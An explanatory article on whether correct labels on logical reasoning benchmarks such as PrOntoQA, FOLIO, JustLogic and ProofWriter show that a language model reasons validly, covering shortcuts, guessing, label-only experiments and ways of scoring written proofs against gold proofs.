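# Does correct label prediction on reasoning benchmarks show that a language model reasons validly?

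## What do a right label and a valid proof each show?

A logical reasoning benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that measures how well a language model draws conclusions from given facts and rules. Most of these benchmarks score only the model's label, the final answer in its reply, such as "true", "false" or "unknown". The main score is label accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's label matches the benchmark's. Models usually write some reasoning before the label, but label accuracy ignores it, so a high score does not show how the model reached its answers. Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in a section heading of *BoardgameQA*: "Does Correct Label Prediction Mean Correct Proof?"

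### A question about a cat

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced a benchmark called PrOntoQA. The table below shows one full question from it. The right-hand column restates each sentence in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects, their properties and their relations, with the quantifiers "all" and "some". ∀x means "for every x", the arrow means "if ... then" and ¬ means "not".

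| Part | Sentence | In first-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Each cat is a carnivore. | ∀x (cat(x) → carnivore(x)) |
| Context | Every carnivore is not herbivorous. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → ¬herbivorous(x)) |
| Context | Carnivores are mammals. | ∀x (carnivore(x) → mammal(x)) |
| Context | All mammals are warm-blooded. | ∀x (mammal(x) → warm_blooded(x)) |
| Context | Mammals are vertebrates. | ∀x (mammal(x) → vertebrate(x)) |
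| Context | Every vertebrate is an animal. | ∀x (vertebrate(x) → animal(x)) |
| Context | Animals are multicellular. | ∀x (animal(x) → multicellular(x)) |
| Query | Fae is a cat. | cat(fae) |
| Query | True or false: Fae is not herbivorous. | ¬herbivorous(fae) |
| Label | True | |

The benchmark also supplies a gold proof, a reference proof that leads to the label. For this question, the proof starts from the premise that Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore. No carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous.

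A proof starts from premises and ends with a conclusion. The three premises here are that Fae is a cat, that cats are carnivores and that carnivores are not herbivorous. The proof doesn't use the other five sentences, but a model has to work that out. Both inferences use modus ponens, the rule that g(a) follows from f(a) and ∀x (f(x) → g(x)). Each such inference is a hop, so the question about Fae needs two hops. A model's chain of thought is whatever text it produces before its label. If that text sets out steps in support of the label, it is a written proof.

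*Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) gives a version that a computer can test. Premises S entail a conclusion C, written S ⊨ C, when every interpretation that makes all of S true also makes C true. An interpretation specifies what the words stand for, such as which things count as cats, which count as carnivores, and which one is Fae. To test for entailment, a program adds the denial of C to S and looks for an interpretation that makes them all true. If there is none, C follows. Here the denial is "Fae is herbivorous", and no interpretation makes it true together with the premises.

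An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false. One version of PrOntoQA uses a scrambled hierarchy of categories, which produces rules such as "All mammals are cats". From that rule and "Fae is a mammal", it follows that Fae is a cat, whatever Fae actually is. A valid argument is sound if its premises are also true. These benchmarks do not score soundness, because their label "true" means only that the query follows from the context.

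An argument can also be invalid even if its premises and conclusion are all true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy, but the argument is invalid because the same form would also lead to the false conclusion that any Swiss Guard who lives there is a pope.

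### Where the questions and labels come from

A program generated the question about Fae. It took a small hierarchy of concepts, picked a starting point and moved up the hierarchy one hop at a time to produce the proof. It then turned the hierarchy and the proof into English. Nobody has to write the gold proof separately, because it existed before the question did. The same is true of ProofWriter, an older benchmark (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) with program-generated facts and rules ("If someone is blue then they are kind") and proofs of up to five hops. A program also generated BoardgameQA, which adds rules that contradict one another and a ranking that determines which rule takes precedence.

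For *FOLIO*, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2022) had students and researchers write premises and 1,430 conclusions in ordinary English and annotate them with first-order formulas, which took 980 hours. One of its stories lists six types of wild turkey, says that Tom is a wild turkey and rules out every type for him except Ocellated. "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is therefore labeled "true", and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is labeled "false". "Joey is a wild turkey" is labeled "unknown" because the premises never mention Joey.

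An "unknown" query has no proof, and neither does its negation. To show that a query is unknown, one must instead describe two situations that both fit the premises, one in which the query holds and one in which it fails. ProofWriter enters "None" where a proof would go. Kazemi and colleagues checked proofs only for questions labeled "proved" or "disproved". BoardgameQA has equal numbers of all three labels, so a third of its questions had no gold proof to check against.

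Conventions also differ for statements that the context cannot prove. One version of ProofWriter treats them as false, and another treats them as unknown. If the query had been "Fae is fond of fish", the right label would be "false" in the first version and "unknown" in the second.

Benchmark labels can also be wrong. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked FOLIO's validation questions by hand and found that 8.4% of the labels were wrong and 42.5% of the entries contained incorrect formulas. Gold proofs written by people also have faults. Ansari and Liza examined 386 human proofs from P-FOLIO, an extension of FOLIO. They had a language model translate each step into a formula, then tested the step for entailment with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Only 202 of the proofs passed every check. Most of the failures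 were minor. Of 230 steps that did not follow from the premises their writers had cited, 191 did follow from the full set of premises. Ansari and Liza attributed 21 of the remaining 39 to human reasoning errors and the rest to faults in the translation or annotation.

### Four things "the model reasons validly" can mean

People who say that a model reasons validly on such questions may mean only that its labels are right. Or they may mean that its written proofs are valid, which requires that each step must be true if the statements it draws on are true, and that the last step settles the query. They may also mean that the proofs are faithful, which requires that the model reached its labels through them. Or they may mean a general ability that holds up on new questions with longer proofs, unfamiliar words or other rules of inference.

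Small changes to the answer about Fae can leave the label correct but introduce an unsupported step into the proof. Suppose a model writes that Fae is a cat, that cats are mammals, that mammals are not herbivorous, and that Fae is therefore not herbivorous, and ends with "True". The label would be marked correct, but nothing in the context supports the claim that mammals are not herbivorous. Carnivores are mammals and are not herbivorous, but other mammals can still eat grass, and the same reasoning about a horse would lead to a false conclusion. The proof is similar to the one about the pope.

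Or suppose the model reaches "Fae is a carnivore", then concludes that Fae is a mammal, that Fae is a vertebrate, and "True". Every step is valid, but the proof never establishes what Fae eats, so it proves something other than the query. Saparov and He call a valid step "misleading" if it is not part of the gold proof. A proof can also skip a step that any reader would fill in, and scoring rules differ in how harshly they penalize such gaps.

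Even when a model gives the right label and writes out the gold proof word for word, the proof may have had nothing to do with the label. Cats and carnivores are ordinary animals, so the model could have recalled from its training text that cats eat meat. It could also have used a shortcut, a feature of the question that predicts the label without any deduction. In the Fae question, only one sentence of the context contains the word "herbivorous", and both that sentence and the query contain "not", so matching the two is enough to answer "True". Nobody can tell from the model's output alone which of these happened. Finding out takes an experiment, such as altering a step of the proof and checking whether the label changes.

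Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that faithfulness does not guarantee validity either. A model that made a mistake about mammals may have accurately described the reasoning that led to it.

To keep a model from relying on remembered facts when it answers new questions, Saparov and He also generate questions about invented creatures, with words such as "wumpus" in place of "cat". But PrOntoQA as they built it uses only modus ponens, and their tests stop at five hops. A model could produce valid and faithful proofs for all of it and still fail on the question about Tom the turkey, which calls for reasoning by elimination.

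### Why benchmarks score labels, and what a proof adds

Labels are easy to score. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, observe that most tests of logical reasoning have answers that a program can compare with a key, such as yes or no, a multiple-choice letter, or a number. Proofs are much harder to score because a single question can have many correct ones. Some five-hop questions in ProofWriter have more than 3,000, even though the sentences come from fixed templates. In free prose, the number of acceptable versions has no obvious limit.

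According to Arkoudas and Batzoglou, label scores can overstate ability because models sometimes reach right answers through inferences that only look plausible. This problem has become more pressing as scores have risen. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark paper from Fudan University and Tencent, reports label scores for three frontier models on seven older benchmarks. On three of these (TruthQuest, SATBench and ZebraLogic), every model scored between 97% and 100%. On FOLIO, all three scored about 85%, and some of the shortfall may be due to the wrong labels that Brunello and colleagues found in the benchmark. Scores this close make it hard to tell the models apart, and they don't measure whether the proofs are valid.

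The label is enough for some users, such as those who want a quick answer and can check it independently, because they lose little if the reasoning behind it was poor. The reasoning matters more when the conclusion has to follow from particular documents, and *HyperLogic* gives contract review, regulatory compliance and the checking of clinical guidelines as examples. A compliance officer who is told "permitted" needs to know which clauses permit it, and will reuse that reasoning on the next case, where a bad step may lead to a wrong answer even if it gave the right one this time. Nwadike and colleagues make a similar argument about teaching, debugging and AI agents that act on their own intermediate results. In mathematics, the proof is most of what people want.

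Nwadike and colleagues also propose a scale for how much evidence a claim about reasoning needs. At Level 0, researchers report only final answers, which show task performance but can't be used to diagnose the reasoning behind it. The FOLIO and ZebraLogic scores above are Level 0 evidence. At Level 1, researchers also publish the chain of thought but do not test it, so they can describe features such as its length but cannot call it correct. Level 2 requires a check of every step. A program should do the checking where the subject allows it. Otherwise, a language model may do it using stated criteria, though the paper treats this as weaker evidence.

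A Level 2 check produces two figures. The step validity rate is the share of valid steps in each written proof, averaged over all proofs. The verified solution rate is the share of proofs in which every step is valid. If a model writes two four-step proofs and one of them contains a single bad step, the step validity rate is 87.5% and the verified solution rate is 50%. The verified solution rate is much closer to what a logician means by a valid proof. But the answer that drifted from carnivores to vertebrates would still pass, because all of its steps are valid, unless the checker also tests whether the last step supports the label.

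Neither figure measures whether the model used its proof. The paper recommends a separate measure for this, the intervention faithfulness rate. Researchers change steps that ought to affect the final answer and count how often it changes as it should. The proposal comes closest to addressing the claim about new questions when it advises benchmark makers to release the program that generates their questions, so that others can test a model on fresh ones instead of a fixed set that may have leaked into its training data. PrOntoQA's program is already public, but FOLIO has none because people wrote it by hand.

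## How can a model get the label right without a valid proof?

A model whose proof goes wrong halfway through still has to output a label, and that label may be right. A model can reach the right label without a valid proof in at least six ways, and it may use several of them on the same benchmark.

### Six routes to a right label

The easiest way is to guess. PrOntoQA has two labels, so random guesses are right half the time on average. FOLIO, ProofWriter and the newer ProverQA each have three (*Prove What You Can*, 2026), which lowers the rate to a third. Exam questions are often as easy to guess. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) collected 6,235 of them in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, and 3,766 have only three options.

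A model can also get the label right by giving the same answer whenever it finds no proof. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from randomly chosen English sentences, with the labels "true", "false" and "uncertain". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered "uncertain" on 67.7% of the questions, although that was the right label for only 34.9%. It got 94.3% of the "uncertain" questions right but only 25.3% of the "true" ones. A model with the same habit would also get FOLIO's question about Joey the wild turkey right, since the label is "unknown".

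A model can get the label right by recall when the conclusion is true in the world. One FOLIO question is whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. A model that has memorized the medal table can answer without using the premises.

Shortcuts come from the way people or programs write the questions. One JustLogic paragraph states that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, that fertilizers contain phosphorus if relics are artifacts, and that fertilizers contain phosphorus if dogs can bark. The query is "Fertilizers contain phosphorus", and the label is "true". A valid proof reaches the conclusion in each of the two cases. But the program that wrote the benchmark makes "true" and "false" queries from the argument's conclusion, so the queried statement always appears in the paragraph, and it takes "uncertain" queries from elsewhere. A simple rule can therefore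 answer "uncertain" if the statement is missing from the paragraph, and otherwise choose between "true" and "false" by looking for negating phrases. Chen and colleagues tried this rule on their own benchmark. It was right 71.8% of the time using only the text, and 79.6% with the generator's record of which sentences match. The higher figure exceeds the accuracy of seven of the ten models in their main comparison.

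A model may also make up a missing premise. Chen and colleagues quote an answer in which OpenAI's o1 writes that it cannot establish "if R then S", but later moves from "M or R" to "M or S", a step that needs that premise. The answer was wrong, but the same invalid step would have earned full credit if the correct label had been "true" for a reason not given in o1's answer. Researchers have also found invented premises in answers to ProofWriter questions.

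A model may also prove a different statement that has the same truth value. In one of FOLIO's tasks, a model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, and the formulas determine the label. As *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) explains, the translation counts as correct whenever that label is right. For example, a model might translate "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" as "Tom is a wild turkey". The story states that Tom is a wild turkey, so the formulas yield "true", which is also the label of the original sentence. On an "unknown" question, a model could garble every premise and still pass, because neither the conclusion nor its negation would follow from the garbled formulas.

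### What a label score implies about proofs

Let A be a model's label accuracy and v the share of questions for which it writes a valid proof. Let g be its chance of getting the label right on the remaining questions. If a valid proof always yields the right label, then

A = v + (1 − v)g, and therefore v = (A − g) / (1 − g).

The share of right labels that have a valid proof behind them is v/A.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions on a two-label benchmark and tosses a coin whenever it has no valid proof. If it proves 60 and guesses 20 of the other 40 correctly, it scores 80%, and valid proofs support 75% of its right labels. Now suppose a second model proves only 50, but a shortcut gives it the right label on 45 of the other 50. It scores 95%, higher than the first model, even though it has fewer valid proofs and they support only 53% of its right labels.

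| Label accuracy (A) | Chance of a right label without a valid proof (g) | Questions with a valid proof (v) | Right labels with a valid proof (v/A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 70% | 88% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| 95% | 33% | 93% | 97% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 53% |

If g is unknown, we know only that v is at most A. If g is zero, every right label has a valid proof, and if g equals A, none does. The formula also assumes that the benchmark's labels are correct. If a label is wrong, a model can be marked wrong despite giving a valid proof.

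The number of labels is a poor guide to g. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of "true", "false" and "unknown" questions, and a model proves 60% of the true and false ones and answers "unknown" to everything else. It has valid proofs for 40% of all questions but scores 73%, because it also gets every "unknown" question right. More than half of the unproved questions are "unknown", so g is 0.56, not the 0.33 that three labels would suggest. As the model proves more of the true and false questions, "unknown" questions make up a larger share of the unproved ones, and g rises.

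Shortcuts can raise g more than that. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on JustLogic. If it guessed blindly whenever it had no proof, v would be 83%. If it used the text-only rule instead, and the rule worked as well on those questions as on the rest, g would be 0.718 and v would be 60%. Chen and colleagues tested how much the models depended on the shortcut by re-scoring them on the questions the rule gets wrong. GPT-5.5 still got 83.2% right, so the shortcut can explain little of its score. DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.9% to 66.2% and Llama3-70B from 64.6% to 49.1%. The human participants did slightly better on these questions than on the full set, which suggests they had not noticed the pattern.

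### The SimpleLogic experiment

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) reported that models trained on program-generated facts and rules could reach 99% accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether a model with scores like these has learned to reason. They used BERT, a small language model that outputs a label without writing a proof.

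Their task, SimpleLogic, contains only facts and if-then rules about a person called Alice. A question might state that Alice is smart and that anyone smart is evil, then ask whether Alice is evil. The label is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Each question uses 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and needs at most six steps of reasoning. Each rule has one to three conditions. The adjectives are arbitrary, so recalled facts don't help answer the questions.

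A short procedure called forward chaining solves every such question. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the question and each later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. This version answered every question of up to ten steps correctly, so if a trained BERT failed on such questions, the cause would not be a lack of capacity.

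Two methods generated the training questions. The rule-first method picks facts and rules at random, then works out the label. The label-first method marks each adjective true or false, then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any question in SimpleLogic, but each produces some kinds more often than others. Each training and test collection contained 560,000 questions, spread evenly over the seven depths from zero to six steps. The table shows BERT's label accuracy at four of these depths.

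| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Altered label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

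BERT was nearly perfect on new questions generated by the method it had trained on, but often close to chance on questions from the other method. Training on both methods did not fix this. When Zhang and colleagues altered the label-first method slightly, so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step questions fell to 55.2%. Forward chaining works the same way however the questions are generated, so a model that had learned it would not have failed like this.

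They traced part of the failure to a simple shortcut, predicting the label from the number of rules. Adding a rule can make new statements provable but can never make a proved statement unprovable, so questions with more rules are more likely to have the label "true". In the rule-first collection, about half of the questions with 38 rules were "true", compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. This correlation follows from how logical consequence works, so almost any collection will have it unless someone deliberately removes it.

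Zhang and colleagues removed the correlation between rule count and label for questions with up to 80 rules, by discarding examples until half of the labels were "true" at each rule count. On this balanced collection, the accuracy of the original rule-first model at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, which shows that it had been using the count. A model trained on the balanced collection did better on label-first questions, scoring 68.1% at six steps compared with the original model's 57.3%, but forward chaining would label every question correctly.

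Removing every such feature would be much harder. Suppose a share p of the questions in some group have the label "true", and p is more than half. Balancing the group means keeping all the "false" questions and an equal number of "true" ones, which leaves 2(1 − p) of the group. Ending up with as many questions as before therefore requires generating 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many. Among rule-first questions with 15 facts, 90.8% were "true", so balancing them takes about 5.5 times as many questions. Among those whose average rule length also fell in a narrow range, the share was 97.5% and the multiple is 20. Among those that also had exactly 58 rules, the share was 99.1% and the multiple is 55.6. There is no limit to how many features people could define or combine, and many would never occur to anyone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing them all is computationally infeasible.

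That conclusion is about the difficulty of filtering random questions, so it does not rule out other ways of building a dataset. The experiment also tested a model that has to produce its label in one pass, whereas a newer model can write out its steps and apply one rule at a time. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that models rewarded only for the final answer can learn to reason this way with the right training data. In one experiment with five-link chains, accuracy on the hardest questions was higher when the training data included easier ones. However, a high score on familiar questions is not enough to show that a model has learned to reason step by step.

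### Hiding the premises or the question

Researchers can test whether a model gets labels right without a proof by removing the text that a proof would need. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the queries from five benchmarks without their premises and told it to answer from prior knowledge.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without premises | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| JustLogic | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 8.3% | 6.3% |
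| ProofWriter | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| FOLIO | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| LogiQA 2.0 (civil service exam questions) | 52.1% | 25.0% |

Accuracy on the program-generated benchmarks stayed close to chance. Accuracy on FOLIO was modestly above chance, but background knowledge may not explain the whole gain, because FOLIO's labels are not equally common and a model can score higher by favoring the most common label. The LogiQA result is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4 answered more than half of the questions correctly without seeing the passages they were about.

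Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges and hid everything but the answer options. In one of them, the options include "perform minor everyday transactions", which is correct, and "perform various everyday transactions", a phrase the law doesn't use. A model that has learned the civil code's wording can tell the two apart without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the right option 38.3% of the time, against 25% by chance.

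Ovcharov then tried to fix this by dropping every question that Haiku could answer in this way in at least five of eight option orders. Haiku's score fell to 20.4% on the 8,128 questions that remained, but GPT-5.6, a stronger model that had played no part in the filtering, still got 51.5% of them right. Most of the other models tested showed little such ability. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to have some, scoring 29.2%, but that was because it chose option A on 92% of the questions, and A was the right answer slightly more often than the other letters.

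Models' scores without the question depended on the format of the options. On LEXam, another legal benchmark, the four-choice questions have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. Models shown only these options scored at chance, because the options mean nothing without the statements.

However, models can also find the right answer without seeing the question by reasoning sensibly about the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that all 12 models they tested beat chance when they saw only the options. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science benchmark. The researchers then read the models' chains of thought. Some relied on crude cues, as when one model chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only item that does not belong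 in a kitchen. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options, or inferred the missing question. When they tried to reconstruct an ARC question and got the answer right, their reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time.

This defense of the models is fair on a science test, which partly measures knowledge of facts, but weaker on a test of deduction. Working out a missing question may take skill, but it does not show that a conclusion follows from the premises, so it still raises g.

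*DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 scored higher on the same questions when told to answer without any logical reasoning. Its score rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor, a set of questions from the LSAT and GMAT, and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0. The gains are small, and such an instruction cannot stop a model from reasoning. But the scores would probably have dropped clearly if they had depended on careful deduction.

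These experiments all show what a model can do without a proof, but not what it does when given the whole question. On ARC, the models in Balepur and colleagues' study did much better with the question than without it, so the options alone cannot fully explain the higher scores.

### Can better questions make labels trustworthy?

If g is too high, benchmark makers can try to lower it in several ways, each of which works against some of the routes above.

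Unfamiliar content makes it harder for a model to answer from recall. PrOntoQA uses invented creatures, and JustLogic uses random sentences that are as likely to contradict the facts as to agree with them. Benchmarks can also include arguments whose validity and believability conflict. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms, divided evenly between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. A model that calls an argument valid whenever it sounds believable gets only half of them right. The organizers also lower a model's score according to how much believability affects its accuracy (*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, 2026).

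But JustLogic also shows the limits of unfamiliar content. GPT-4 scored at chance on it without the premises, yet a rule that does no reasoning scores 79.6% when given them. Unfamiliar words can also cause errors. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked about the order of two people. When they replaced the direction words with invented ones, every model did badly, even when told what the new words meant. A wrong label on such a question may reflect trouble with the vocabulary more than a failure of logic.

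When a benchmark has equal numbers of each label, a model that always gives the same answer can't score above chance. In *LogiConBench* (2026), each list assigns truth values to two to five statements, and the model must judge whether the list is consistent, meaning that the statements can all have those values at once. With five statements and no worked examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku got 95.1% of the consistent lists right and 2.4% of the inconsistent ones. Because there were equal numbers of both, its overall score was 48.75%, which is about chance. If nine lists in ten had been consistent, the same accuracy on each type would have given it a score of about 86%.

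Balancing the labels is less effective against a model that proves what it can and answers "unknown" to the rest. The labels in the worked example above were balanced, and g was still 0.56. Reporting accuracy separately for each label, as Chen and colleagues do, reveals this pattern.

**Distractors** are extra sentences that the proof does not need. They can work against a model that matches words, but only if they contain the words it would match. The question about Fae has five unused sentences, but none mentions being herbivorous, so the shortcut still works. Adding "Every reptile is herbivorous" would make it harder to use. Jiang and Zhai's distractors were about people unrelated to the query, so a model could ignore them by looking for the right names. Even so, they changed 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right. Its average accuracy hardly moved,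 so label accuracy alone would not have revealed these changes.

**Paired questions** that differ in one premise are a stronger test. If "Each cat is a carnivore" in the Fae question becomes "Each cow is a carnivore", nothing connects Fae to carnivores, and "Fae is not herbivorous" no longer follows. A model that relies on memorized facts about what cats eat, or that matches "not herbivorous" in the query with the same words in the context, will answer "True" both times and get only one right. A benchmark that requires both answers to be correct would give it no credit for the pair.

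Pairs also partly solve the problem Zhang and colleagues raised. The two versions have the same number of facts and rules and the same average rule length, but different labels, so none of those features can predict the label. This also avoids generating and discarding millions of questions. Features that the changed premise affects, such as whether the word "cat" appears twice, could still predict the label. *LogiConBench* includes a similar test, in which a consistent and an inconsistent list differ in a single truth value. The best models' accuracy fell to around 80%.

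Requiring correct answers to several related questions makes a model less likely to pass by guessing. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 questions with four reworded versions of each. One question is whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that rain makes the ground wet. The variants replace the rule with its contrapositive ("If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"), add a double negation, ask whether the ground is *not* wet, or change only the phrasing. A model passes a set if it answers all five versions correctly. Blind guessing among three answers would succeed about once in 243 attempts. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the sets. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, answered 98.6% of the original questions correctly and passed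 96.9% of the sets.

Jiang and Zhai found a similar gap with longer questions. On lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right, but it got both the original and an equivalent version right for only 56.8% of pairs. Its average over both versions was 73.1%. A model that knew the answer to 46% of the pairs and tossed a coin for each remaining question would have the same average and would get both right about 60% of the time. Guessing on half of the questions would therefore produce roughly this result, although other explanations could fit too.

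Researchers can check whether a model answers multiple-choice questions consistently by changing the order of the options. GPT-3.5 scored 57.3% on ReClor, but its score fell to 32.1% when Chung and colleagues required the right answer in all four orders.

A model can fail a consistency test for reasons other than a missing proof. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of Gu and Chen's 250 questions about "all" and "some", and all 119 answers were wrong. These errors seem to come from too much caution rather than from guessing. A model can also pass without deducing anything from premises. One of the sets asks in five ways whether cats are mammals, and a model that already knows they are mammals only has to keep track of the negations.

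**Longer proofs and new rules** make the patterns a model has learned from familiar questions less useful. Chen and colleagues measure the depth of each JustLogic question by the number of inferences in its proof. DeepSeek R1 scored 90.0% on questions with one to three inferences and 65.0% on those with eight to eleven. When they added a rule that uses "and", which the original benchmark lacks, accuracy across six models changed by only about one percentage point on average.

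Longer questions don't always need longer proofs, though. Jiang and Zhai always ask about the two people at the ends of the line. Someone at the end has only one neighbor and so appears in only one statement. If Amy is at one end and her statement is "Amy is in front of Bob", she must be in front of everyone else. A model can answer from this one statement, however long the line is. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and say that a right answer does not show that a model has reconstructed the whole chain. GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort averaged 99.9% label accuracy on the original wording for lines of up to 1,024 people, but that does not show which method it used.

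**Answers too large to guess** reduce g directly. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) makes multiple-choice logic questions harder by having models combine judgments about several options. *LogiConBench* goes further and asks for every list of truth values that a set of statements allows. Two statements have four possible lists, each either consistent or inconsistent. Since every question has at least one list of each kind, there are 2⁴ − 2 = 14 possible answers. Three statements give 254, and five give more than four billion.

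Scores fell steeply. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-5 judged single lists correctly about 92% of the time but found the complete set for only 34% of questions on average, the best result of the 14 models. Much of the drop may reflect the number of chances to make a mistake, so it does not show that most of the 92% was guesswork. A question with four statements has 16 lists to judge. If GPT-5 judged each one independently with its measured accuracy of 93%, it would get all 16 right 31% of the time, and its actual score was 29.9%. For three statements, the same calculation predicts 53%, and the actual score was 50.5%. The calculation is less accurate for two statements, where it predicts 75% and the actual score was 41%, and for five, where it predicts 3% and the actual score was 16%.

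When the answer is this large, g is close to zero and nearly every right answer must come from some real reasoning. Labels are most trustworthy in this case, but the written proof can still contain a bad step. A model can make a mistake and correct it silently, or check cases without writing them down, so someone still has to check whether the written steps are valid.

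## How is a model's proof compared with a gold proof?

The most direct way to check a written proof is to compare it with the gold proof. Benchmark makers do this in several ways, and the same proof can pass under one and fail under another. The strictest methods accept only a copy of the gold proof. Looser ones give credit for parts of it, or accept any sentence that follows from the earlier ones.

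### Matching the whole proof

ProofWriter treats a proof as a graph whose nodes are facts and rules. An arrow from a fact to a rule means the fact meets one of the rule's conditions, and an arrow from a rule to a fact means the fact follows from the rule. In one example, Charlie is blue and big, blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone big and young is quiet. The proof that Charlie is quiet goes from "Charlie is blue" to "Charlie is kind" to "Charlie is young", which together with "Charlie is big" meets both conditions of the last rule. The model refers to the supplied facts and rules by number, as in "fact16" and "rule11", and writes out only its conclusions.

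Tafjord and colleagues gave a proof one point if its graph exactly matched a gold graph, and zero otherwise. A proof with one unnecessary fact therefore scores zero, the same as a nonsensical proof. When they compared their model with PRover, an older system that does not generate intermediate conclusions, they left those conclusions out of the match. In that comparison, a proof with the right facts, rules and arrows passes even if an intermediate conclusion is wrong.

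A scorer can also compare the proof's text with the gold text, which is stricter still. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on formulas built from "and", "or" and "if ... then", with proofs written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. On 100 questions from their broadest set, one model gave the right label 86 times. Lean also accepted every step in 72 of those cases, but only 30 outputs matched the gold text.

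Part of the gap probably arises because the gold text records a whole search, in which a program tries alternatives in a fixed order and writes down each dead end before backing out. Exact matching gives no credit to a model that tries the same alternatives in another order. It was less of a problem for finished proofs of true statements. Of the 52 that Lean accepted across four sets of questions, 8 differed from the gold text.

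### Scoring the parts separately

*Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a benchmark in which models explain the answers to science questions by building trees. The leaves of a tree are sentences chosen from a supplied list, the intermediate nodes are new sentences that the model writes, and the root is the answer. In one tree, two supplied sentences combine to give "Eruptions block sunlight", which combines with another supplied sentence to give the answer.

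Three of the scores need a measure of overlap. If G is the set of items in the gold proof and M is the set in the model's proof, then

precision P = |G ∩ M| / |M|, recall R = |G ∩ M| / |G|, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision falls when the model's proof includes items that the gold proof lacks, and recall falls when it leaves out items from the gold proof. F1 is 1 only if both proofs contain exactly the same items.

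The scorer first pairs each intermediate sentence in the model's tree with the gold sentence that rests on the most similar set of leaves. It then computes four scores:

- **Leaves** is the F1 of the supplied sentences used.
- **Steps** is the F1 of the individual inferences. An inference counts as right only if it has exactly the same inputs as its gold counterpart.
- **Intermediates** is the F1 of the new sentences. A sentence counts as right if BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity in meaning, gives it more than 0.28 against the gold sentence.
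- **Overall** is 1 if the other three are all perfect, and 0 otherwise.

Scoring the parts of a proof separately helps to locate a fault. One model was asked to explain why a person can't see someone in a dark room. It chose the right leaves but combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" to conclude that the person outside can see the person inside. The leaves score is perfect, but the step is invalid and its conclusion contradicts the answer.

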